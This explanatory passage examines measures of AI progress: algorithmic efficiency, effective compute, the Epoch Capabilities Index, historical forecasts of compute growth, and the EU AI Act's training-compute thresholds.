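Efficiency therefore grew about 6× a year, but the estimate depends a lot on which model family sets the slope. Llama 2 gives 4× and Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range is 1×, which would mean no progress, to 50×. The central estimate may be higher than the one from 2024 because post-training also raises benchmark scores, and the earlier study excluded it. The ranges are wide enough that the two results are compatible.

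### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Both studies assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing modern improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements tested reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers could not test, such as better data, brought the reduction to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study inferred for roughly the same period.

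Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that help more as models grow. The clearest case is the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. To reach one level of loss in the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute, it needed 29 times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the training compute of 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The move to transformers and the better split between parameters and tokens account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed a factor of 2.6. For a small project using 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress may have produced a 20× gain, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give.

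The extrapolation goes far beyond the largest model in the experiments, which had 29 million parameters. A better-tuned LSTM could also narrow the gap. But the direct measurements show the transformer's advantage growing with scale, which is good evidence against a single efficiency rate for all scales.

If efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of growth also depends on the model used for comparison. Suppose developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A high measured rate therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has recently found a better method.

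### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the two trends by multiplying them. With training compute growing 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×:

5 × 3 = 15× a year

Effective compute would then double about every three months and grow 760,000-fold in five years. Ho and Denain's range of 1× to 50× for efficiency implies that effective compute grows 5× to 250× a year, so its growth is much less certain than the compute trend.

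Ho and colleagues (2024) calculated the total since 2014 in the same way. They multiplied a millionfold increase in physical compute by their 22,000-fold gain in efficiency to get 22 billion. However, no model in their data showed even a 10,000-fold efficiency gain, and they warned that the figure does not account for differences between scales.

The product assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with an extreme alternative:

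capability = min(algorithms, compute) × compute

Suppose both inputs start at 10, so either formula gives a capability of 100. Doubling the quality of algorithms raises the simple product to 200, but the alternative stays at 100 until compute catches up. If the alternative is right, some of the growth credited to algorithms depends on growth in compute, and if compute stopped growing, that growth would stop too.

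*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to keep building larger ones. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale. We can't tell from past data how many they would find.

### Returns to research effort

Better algorithms come from people doing research, so more researchers should mean faster progress. Economists usually model this as

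growth rate of technology = θ × S × A^(−φ)

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and θ is a constant. If φ is above zero, every advance makes the next one harder to find, and a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Steady growth then requires ever more researchers. Some versions raise S to a power below one, because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work.

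Bloom, Jones and colleagues found this pattern across many industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). By the mid-2010s, keeping up with Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over that time, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times. The transistor count therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of the number of researchers.

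The result of a similar calculation for AI depends heavily on how effort is measured. Algorithmic efficiency growing 3× a year doubles 1.6 times a year. If NeurIPS submissions, which grew 18% a year, are a fair measure of the number of researchers, each doubling of researchers brought more than six doublings of efficiency. But researchers also need compute for experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose 1.8-fold in a year, and because prices fell, the amount of compute would have grown faster than spending. Measured by the amount of compute, each doubling of effort brought only a little over one doubling of efficiency.

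Which input limits progress is still an open question. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that compute is the limit, because an idea that helps only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test. A developer without the chips for a large test might never discover its value.

Chinchilla is a partial counterexample. To find the best split between model size and training data, Hoffmann and colleagues compared models trained with at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP each, about half a percent of Gopher's training compute. They needed hundreds of runs, but none near frontier size. Kaplan and colleagues had missed the result partly because of how they set up their experiments, so better judgement was worth a lot of compute here.

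AI tools may be changing the balance between researchers and compute. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. If agents take over much of the programming, headcounts will understate research effort, and compute for experiments is more likely to become the bottleneck.

### What a point on the capabilities index means

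The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the broadest available measure of output to set against these inputs. It uses the same S-shaped relationship as above:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting many models and benchmarks at once gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that overlap with both. Ho and Denain's original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

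The frontier of the index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. The last column of the table shows how much training compute would have grown on its 5× trend, not the compute each model used.

| Model | Release | ECI | Compute trend, September 2024 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 1.5 |
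| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 24 |

Capability has risen in a straight line while compute has grown exponentially. This fits the Llama results, where multiplying compute by a given factor adds a fixed amount of capability. At the average slope of those results, 5× more compute each year adds 0.27 a year on Ho and Denain's scale, about half of the frontier's yearly rise of 0.55. Ho and Denain take the rest as their estimate of algorithmic progress.

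The index has an arbitrary zero point, like the Celsius scale, so the ratio of two scores doesn't show how many times more capable one model is than another. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. On this scale, GPT-6 Astra's score is 1.28 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If Epoch AI had set the two reference models at 30 and 50 instead, Astra would score 66 and the ratio would be 2.2, with no change in the data.

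Differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-6 Astra is 16 points above GPT-5, or 0.8 times the gap between the two reference models. But a constant rise in points doesn't show whether practical progress is slowing or speeding up. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. If Epoch AI's conversion still held, a steady 14 points a year would mean a sevenfold increase in time horizon each year, so linear progress on the index would be exponential progress in time horizon.

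A single score also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. Specialised models can score low overall even if they excel in their own field. The benchmarks behind the original version leaned towards mathematics and reasoning, so the index may overstate general progress when those subjects improve fastest.

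### Gains from reinforcement learning and longer answers

Capability began improving faster in 2024 without a matching increase in the growth of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that frontier capability rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. It links the change to a greater focus on reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Non-reasoning models have advanced by only 6 points a year.

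The exact date of the change, April 2024, is doubtful. It is five months before OpenAI's first reasoning models, and scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. When Ho and Denain's team tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data, it found one in 38% of the cases that had none. The acceleration itself is better supported, since Epoch AI found strong evidence of it in three of the four measures it examined, including METR's time horizon.

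Individual models show how much these methods can replace pre-training. On Ho and colleagues' (2025) scale, GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, scores 2.09. The small reasoning model o1-mini scores 2.16, and GPT-5 scores 2.65. By the average Llama slope, going from GPT-4.5's score to GPT-5's through scale alone would take 28 times as much compute:

e^((2.65 − 2.09) / 0.168) ≈ 28

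The slopes of the individual families give estimates from 16 to about 100 times. Yet GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Gundlach and colleagues cite a more cautious estimate by Ho and Berg, who equate the shift to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

Some of this gain requires more compute each time the model is used, because its answers are longer. A model with 37 billion active parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, needs about 4 × 10^13 FLOP for an answer of 500 tokens. If it reasons for 20,000 tokens first, it needs about 40 times as much. A million such answers would still take less than a two-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, so testing a model this way takes relatively little compute. A little over two billion answers would take more compute than the training run.

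## From the three curves to the claim that AI has become far more powerful

The argument from the three curves to more powerful AI has two versions. The first is about the past:

1. Since 2012, training compute, chip speed and the number of machine learning researchers have all grown many times over.
2. These inputs are among the main causes of what AI systems can do.
3. Returns to them have not fallen so fast that the growth made little difference.
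4. Therefore, AI systems have become far more powerful.

The second is about the future:

1. The same inputs have grown steeply for more than a decade.
2. They will keep growing steeply for years.
3. More of them will keep making AI systems more capable.
4. Therefore, AI systems will become far more powerful than they are today.

We can check the first conclusion by testing old and new systems against each other, so we need the curves only to explain an improvement that other data already show. The second conclusion depends entirely on the trends and on the link between inputs and capability, because nobody can yet test the systems of 2030. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the second conclusion.

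Training compute matters most in both. It is the only one of the three measures that applies to an individual model, and scaling laws connect it to how well that model predicts text. Chip speed is one of the factors multiplied to give training compute, so it isn't a separate reason to expect better models. It matters mainly for the second premise about the future, since faster chips at the same price let compute grow even when budgets don't. Attendance is a proxy for research, which produces the better algorithms that the other two curves leave out. But it is a poor measure of research at the companies that train the largest models.

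### Who uses the argument

OpenAI made the second version in 2018 with the compute curve alone. It thought growth could continue because start-ups were designing AI chips, developers could combine several ways of spreading work across chips, and companies could afford far larger machines. The largest training runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2018), Ben Garfinkel quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the trend was a reason to prepare for systems "far outside today's capabilities". OpenAI argued that a reasonable chance of rapid progress was enough to make work on safety and misuse urgent, without predicting that such systems would arrive.

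AISafety.info points out that the largest models of 2024 took billions of times more computing power to train than those of 2010, even without counting better software, and concludes that AI has become smarter as a result. It then asks whether such trends will bring AI to human level. It supports its case with measures of performance as well as inputs, citing benchmark scores and the growing length of the tasks that models can complete.

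An essay that OpenAI published in September 2026 again relies on compute alone, attributing progress in machine intelligence "at a high level" to increasing computational power. The 2018 post had listed algorithms, data and compute as drivers. OpenAI adopted the newer view in about 2017, after several of its projects had shown consistent returns to scale, and then sought much more compute than it had planned to use. The essay's conclusion is similar to the 2018 post's but more urgent. It calls for extreme caution and warns that nobody is prepared for a continued rapid rise.

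Pilz and colleagues credit the growth of training compute with enabling chatbots, image generation and the prediction of protein structures. The protein example is the weakest of the three. According to *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), DeepMind's protein program, AlphaFold, needed only a few weeks on 16 of Google's chips, probably at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars.

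Governments use the argument too. The European Union's AI Act treats a large amount of training compute as a sign that a model may be dangerous.

### Inputs are not outputs

A reader of AISafety.info's introduction objected that growing inputs are not evidence of growing outputs. A company can double its budget and get nothing for it. The same reader challenged the introduction's claim that AI could now drive cars, because self-driving companies keep their most informative data secret and have often missed their own deadlines.

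AISafety.info accepted the general point and replied that this is why the success of the scaling hypothesis was so surprising. The hypothesis, which might have been false, is that making the same kind of network larger and training it with more compute is enough to produce new abilities. *Transformative AI and Compute* links it to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that, over the history of AI, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human expertise. It also cites a 2016 survey in which leading AI researchers rated cheaper computing at least as important to past progress as any other factor, including research effort, training data and funding.

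The reply works well for the first version of the argument, and evidence since 2018 has strengthened it. But the objection still applies to individual claims about what AI can do. AISafety.info lacked adequate evidence for its claim about self-driving cars and took the claim off its website while it investigated. The objection also applies to the second version, because a relationship that has held so far may weaken, and GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 while probably using less training compute.

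### One cause behind all three curves

Investment pushes up all three curves, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence that AI has become far more powerful. When investors put money into AI, developers buy more chips, chipmakers spend more on new designs, and companies hire more researchers and send more recruiters to conferences. The curves would rise together even if the money produced little progress.

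A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each curve is twice as likely to rise steeply if AI is progressing fast as if it isn't. If the curves were independent, all three together would favour fast progress by

2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1

The three curves partly share a cause, but chip design also advances for its own reasons, and attendance depends partly on the size of the venue. The second and third curves therefore add some evidence to the first, though less than they would if all three were independent. If one cause moved all three in step, the second and third would add nothing, and the odds would stay at 2 to 1.

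Higher spending played an especially large part in OpenAI's original trend. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Ryan Carey (2018) calculated that the largest training runs grew tenfold every 0.97 years, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. On a logarithmic scale, lower prices therefore explain 8% to 24% of the growth (0.97 / 12 to 0.97 / 4), and higher spending explains the rest.

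Rising investment is itself some evidence of progress, because investors respond to results. OpenAI, for example, bought more compute because scaling had worked in its own projects. But investors can be wrong, as those who backed expert systems in the 1980s were.

The better reply is that the argument treats the inputs as causes of progress, and causes don't have to be independent. If more compute makes a model better, it does so regardless of why someone paid for it. This answers the objection to the first version of the argument, but the second is weakened because all three curves depend on the same money. A fall in investment could slow all of them at once, so growth in one can't be relied on to make up for a slowdown in another.

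### Record models and typical models

Charts of training compute usually follow the largest models, and Garfinkel points out that this makes OpenAI's data relevant to only one view of how progress happens. The largest models are the right ones to measure if progress depends on what the best-funded team can do, but they provide fairly little information if it depends on how much compute a typical talented researcher has.

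The largest training runs are rare. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that in the median year since 2010, only three notable models used more than a tenth as much compute as the largest run.

Comparing extreme models can also exaggerate growth. CNAS (2024), a think tank on American security policy, tells policymakers that training compute rose ten-billion-fold from 2010 to 2022. That is about 180 times the rise along Sevilla and colleagues' trend line.

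The largest models are still a reasonable group to follow for the claim that the most capable AI systems have become far more powerful. Millions of people use a few large models, and other developers adapt them to narrower tasks. Lohn and Musser describe this as a way of sharing the investment, because adapting a model takes far less computing than training it. The record doesn't support the claim that AI research in general uses billions of times more compute than it used to.

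### Garfinkel's objection

Garfinkel argued that OpenAI's finding could just as easily be bad news. People already had some idea of how fast AI was improving when OpenAI showed in 2018 that compute had grown much faster than most of them thought. The finding didn't change how much AI had improved, so each unit of compute must have contributed less than they had believed. They had also overestimated how long the growth could last, since such fast growth soon becomes unaffordable. If compute was the main driver of progress, progress should slow down soon, with AI still disappointingly far from its goals.

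Someone who assumed that the compute of leading models had followed Moore's law over the 61 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would have expected about a 5.8-fold increase, or 0.76 orders of magnitude. The actual increase was about 300,000-fold, or 5.5 orders of magnitude. If all the progress came from compute, each order of magnitude produced only about a seventh as much progress as this person had thought.

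This does not by itself change the forecast for next year. The return is seven times smaller, but compute is growing seven times faster, so the two errors cancel out. The pessimistic conclusion follows only if growth in compute slows. If that growth fell back to the rate of Moore's law, progress from compute would also fall to a seventh of its former rate.

Garfinkel considered this the default reading, because people read similar trends in other fields that way. Spending on drug research has grown exponentially while the rate of new drugs has stayed flat, and the industry treats this as a problem rather than a sign that breakthroughs are coming. He thought treating AI differently required clear and compelling reasons.

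Garfinkel also described what such a reason might look like. Someone could estimate the compute needed to match the human brain, show that developers would reach that level before growth stopped, and argue that this much compute was nearly sufficient for human-level AI. Faster growth in compute would then bring human-level AI closer, perhaps from ten years away to five. He doubted that anyone could make all three steps convincing.

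One weakness in his argument is that it assumes people already knew how capable AI systems were. If capability depends on compute and the quality of algorithms, then finding more compute than expected means either that the algorithms are worse than people thought or that the systems are more capable. In 2018 there was no common scale of capability, so the unexpected compute could have been partly evidence that the systems were more capable than people thought.

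Garfinkel's premises have since held up better than his conclusion. The 3.4-month doubling ended almost at once, and he had expected it to end before long. But growth settled at about 5× a year, and capability did not slow with it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier began to rise faster in 2024 with no matching change in compute, largely because of reasoning models. Garfinkel had made his prediction conditional on no "major changes to the status quo", and reasoning models may well count as one. His objection is still a good warning against treating a surprisingly large input as a reason for optimism about the output.

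### Carey's forecast of 2018

Carey estimated how long anyone could afford the trend. He assumed that the largest project so far, AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million including preliminary runs. With compute growing tenfold every 0.97 years and prices falling slowly, he calculated that the cost of the largest project would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He then set two ceilings:

- A technology company could spend at most $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would reach this in about 3.5 to 4.5 years.
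- The American government could spend at most $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share it had devoted to the Manhattan Project. The trend would reach this in five to six years.

New hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add three to four years, which gives Carey's overall range of 3.5 to 10 years. Carey mistakenly used the number of years per tenfold increase where the formula needs the number of tenfold increases per year. Both are close to one, so the mistake makes the two spending limits only 7–9% too late.

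The trend in training compute ended well before companies became unable to afford it. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) found that the compute used in the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the three years before. Returning to the trend would have taken a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3. Several companies could have paid the $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion this would have cost, but none did.

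Carey called his figures upper bounds, so an earlier end doesn't contradict them. He was right that the trend could not last. But his method assumed that growth would continue at the same rate until it hit a ceiling, when it actually slowed early and then lasted much longer. On his trend, the largest training run would have reached about 10^27 FLOP by April 2022. Grok 4, released in 2025, used an estimated half of that.

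At the slower rate, training costs would also reach his ceilings later. If Grok 4 cost $500 million and the cost of the largest run grows 3.5× a year, that cost will pass $20 billion in mid-2028 and $200 billion in 2030. The $20 billion ceiling already looks too low as a limit on what a company can spend, since OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

Carey's second question was whether the trend would pass the compute of a human brain before the trend ended. He calculated this milestone by multiplying the brain's speed by the 18 years it takes a person to grow up. An AI that used this much compute, and learned as efficiently as a person from similar data and built-in knowledge, should be able to learn what an 18-year-old can. Estimates of the brain's speed differ enormously, so estimates of the milestone do too.

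| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | 18 years of operation (FLOP) | Training compute of a model, relative to this |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13, the lowest estimate | 1.7 × 10^22 | AlphaGo Zero (2017): about 9 times as much |
| 10^16 | 5.7 × 10^24 | GPT-4 (2023): about 4 times as much |
| 10^18, Carey's median | 5.7 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (2025): about 0.9 times as much |
| 10^25, the highest estimate | 5.7 × 10^33 | No model comes close |

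Carey expected the median milestone within 3.5 years if the trend held, but it took about seven. In March 2019, a forecaster on the Effective Altruism Forum used 10^16 FLOP/s and expected a project to reach the 18-year level within two years if the trend held, or within five if growth slowed. GPT-4 reached that level after four years, so the more cautious forecast was right.

Reaching a milestone turned out to mean little. The frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at much the same rate before and after Grok 4, with no jump. Current systems probably learn less efficiently than people do, so Carey added a second milestone to allow for this. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which would take a person nearly 300 years at an hour per game. Replacing 18 years with 300 raises the median milestone to about 9 × 10^27 FLOP, some 18 times Grok 4's compute. Carey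 thought human-level AI could come before or after this point. Estimates of the brain's speed alone span 11 orders of magnitude, so these milestones can't provide the compelling reason that Garfinkel asked for.

### Lohn and Musser's forecast of 2022

Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, projected the 3.4-month doubling in training compute forward and priced it at Google's cloud rates. Their estimates are low because they assumed that the chips always ran at their advertised maximum speed, which gave a price of about $450 per petaflop/s-day. A model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021. By October 2022, it would have cost $3.5 billion, as much as the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory. By May 2023, it would have cost more than the $13.25 billion spent on finding the Higgs boson. In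 June 2026, a single training run would have cost more than the yearly output of the United States.

Cheaper chips would have moved the last date only to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. The supply of chips led to a similar deadline. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. By the end of 2025, one model would have needed all of them for three years. The figure of 35 million was almost certainly too high, as they acknowledged, but because training compute was growing more than tenfold a year, a tenfold error would have moved the date by only a year.

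They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have broken. By their own figures it had, since GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days when the trend predicted 20,000. Yet they wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. They correctly expected growth to slow rather than stop. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, a later follow-up, describes training compute for the largest models as still rising this decade, but more slowly.

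Their predictions were less accurate. They expected researchers to turn away from ever larger general models towards better algorithms and specific applications. They also considered data congestion between processors arguably the main obstacle to larger models. They estimated that a hypothetical GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days. The real GPT-4, released 14 months later, took about 240,000, according to Epoch AI's estimate. As a distant example, they described a model with 100 trillion parameters that would need 83,000 chips for a year and cost over $2 billion. Grok 4 used at least that much compute for roughly $500 million.

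Better algorithms became more important, as reasoning models show, but training runs also grew larger. Lohn and Musser had shown only that one particular growth rate was impossible, not that scaling was nearly over.

More recent forecasts describe a gradual slowdown. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and releasing the product. Investors facing costs in the hundreds of billions of dollars will prefer to spend in stages and check the returns before committing more. On this view, compute growth slows well before anyone reaches the limit of what they could pay.

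### Compute thresholds in law

The EU AI Act turns the link between compute and capability into a legal rule. Regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, has "high-impact capabilities" if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The law then classes it as a model with systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. The American AI Diffusion Framework also used a compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP, to decide which models to control.

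The case for such a rule is mostly practical. A developer can calculate a model's compute before training starts, but can test its abilities only once the model exists. Compute is also easier to measure than data or algorithms, and it correlates with benchmark scores, so Epoch AI considers it a useful proxy for capability. A high threshold also exempts small companies. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic has said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

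The main argument against a fixed threshold is that it doesn't change as training compute grows. The 10^25 FLOP threshold dates from 2023, when GPT-4's training compute was only about twice that amount. Grok 4's is about 50 times the threshold. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. It had no compute estimate for eight of the 33 and included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Of the other 25, 12 had estimates within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold, which is the average error of estimates based on benchmark scores.

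The number is certainly higher now. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, forecasts a total of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would only delay the increase. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528 across its scenarios.

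A fixed threshold also misses capable models that took less compute to train. A European Commission spokesperson told Out-Law, a legal news service, that DeepSeek had shown developers can reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

These two problems call for opposite corrections. If the law is meant to cover only the largest models of the day, the threshold should rise with the frontier, by about 5× a year. If it is meant to cover any model above a fixed level of capability, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, by perhaps 3× a year. After three years the two aims lead to very different numbers:

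10^25 × 5^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The right choice depends on the source of the danger. The largest models may bring unfamiliar risks because nobody has much experience with them, which is a reason to follow the frontier. But a model that could help someone build a weapon does not become safer when larger models are built.

The law works around this by letting the Commission change the threshold or add benchmarks as technology develops, and by letting the EU's AI Office classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its compute. The threshold therefore works best as a first filter for deciding which models regulators examine. This flexibility has a drawback. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Samuel Carey, 2025) argues that "systemic risk" in the Act is less a concrete threshold than a stand-in for uncertainty about these models, and that the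 Act makes this uncertainty permanent instead of resolving it.

The European Commission has been slow to change the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to contest the classification. In April 2026, four months before the rules for general-purpose models were due to become enforceable, the Commission had still not committed to an update.
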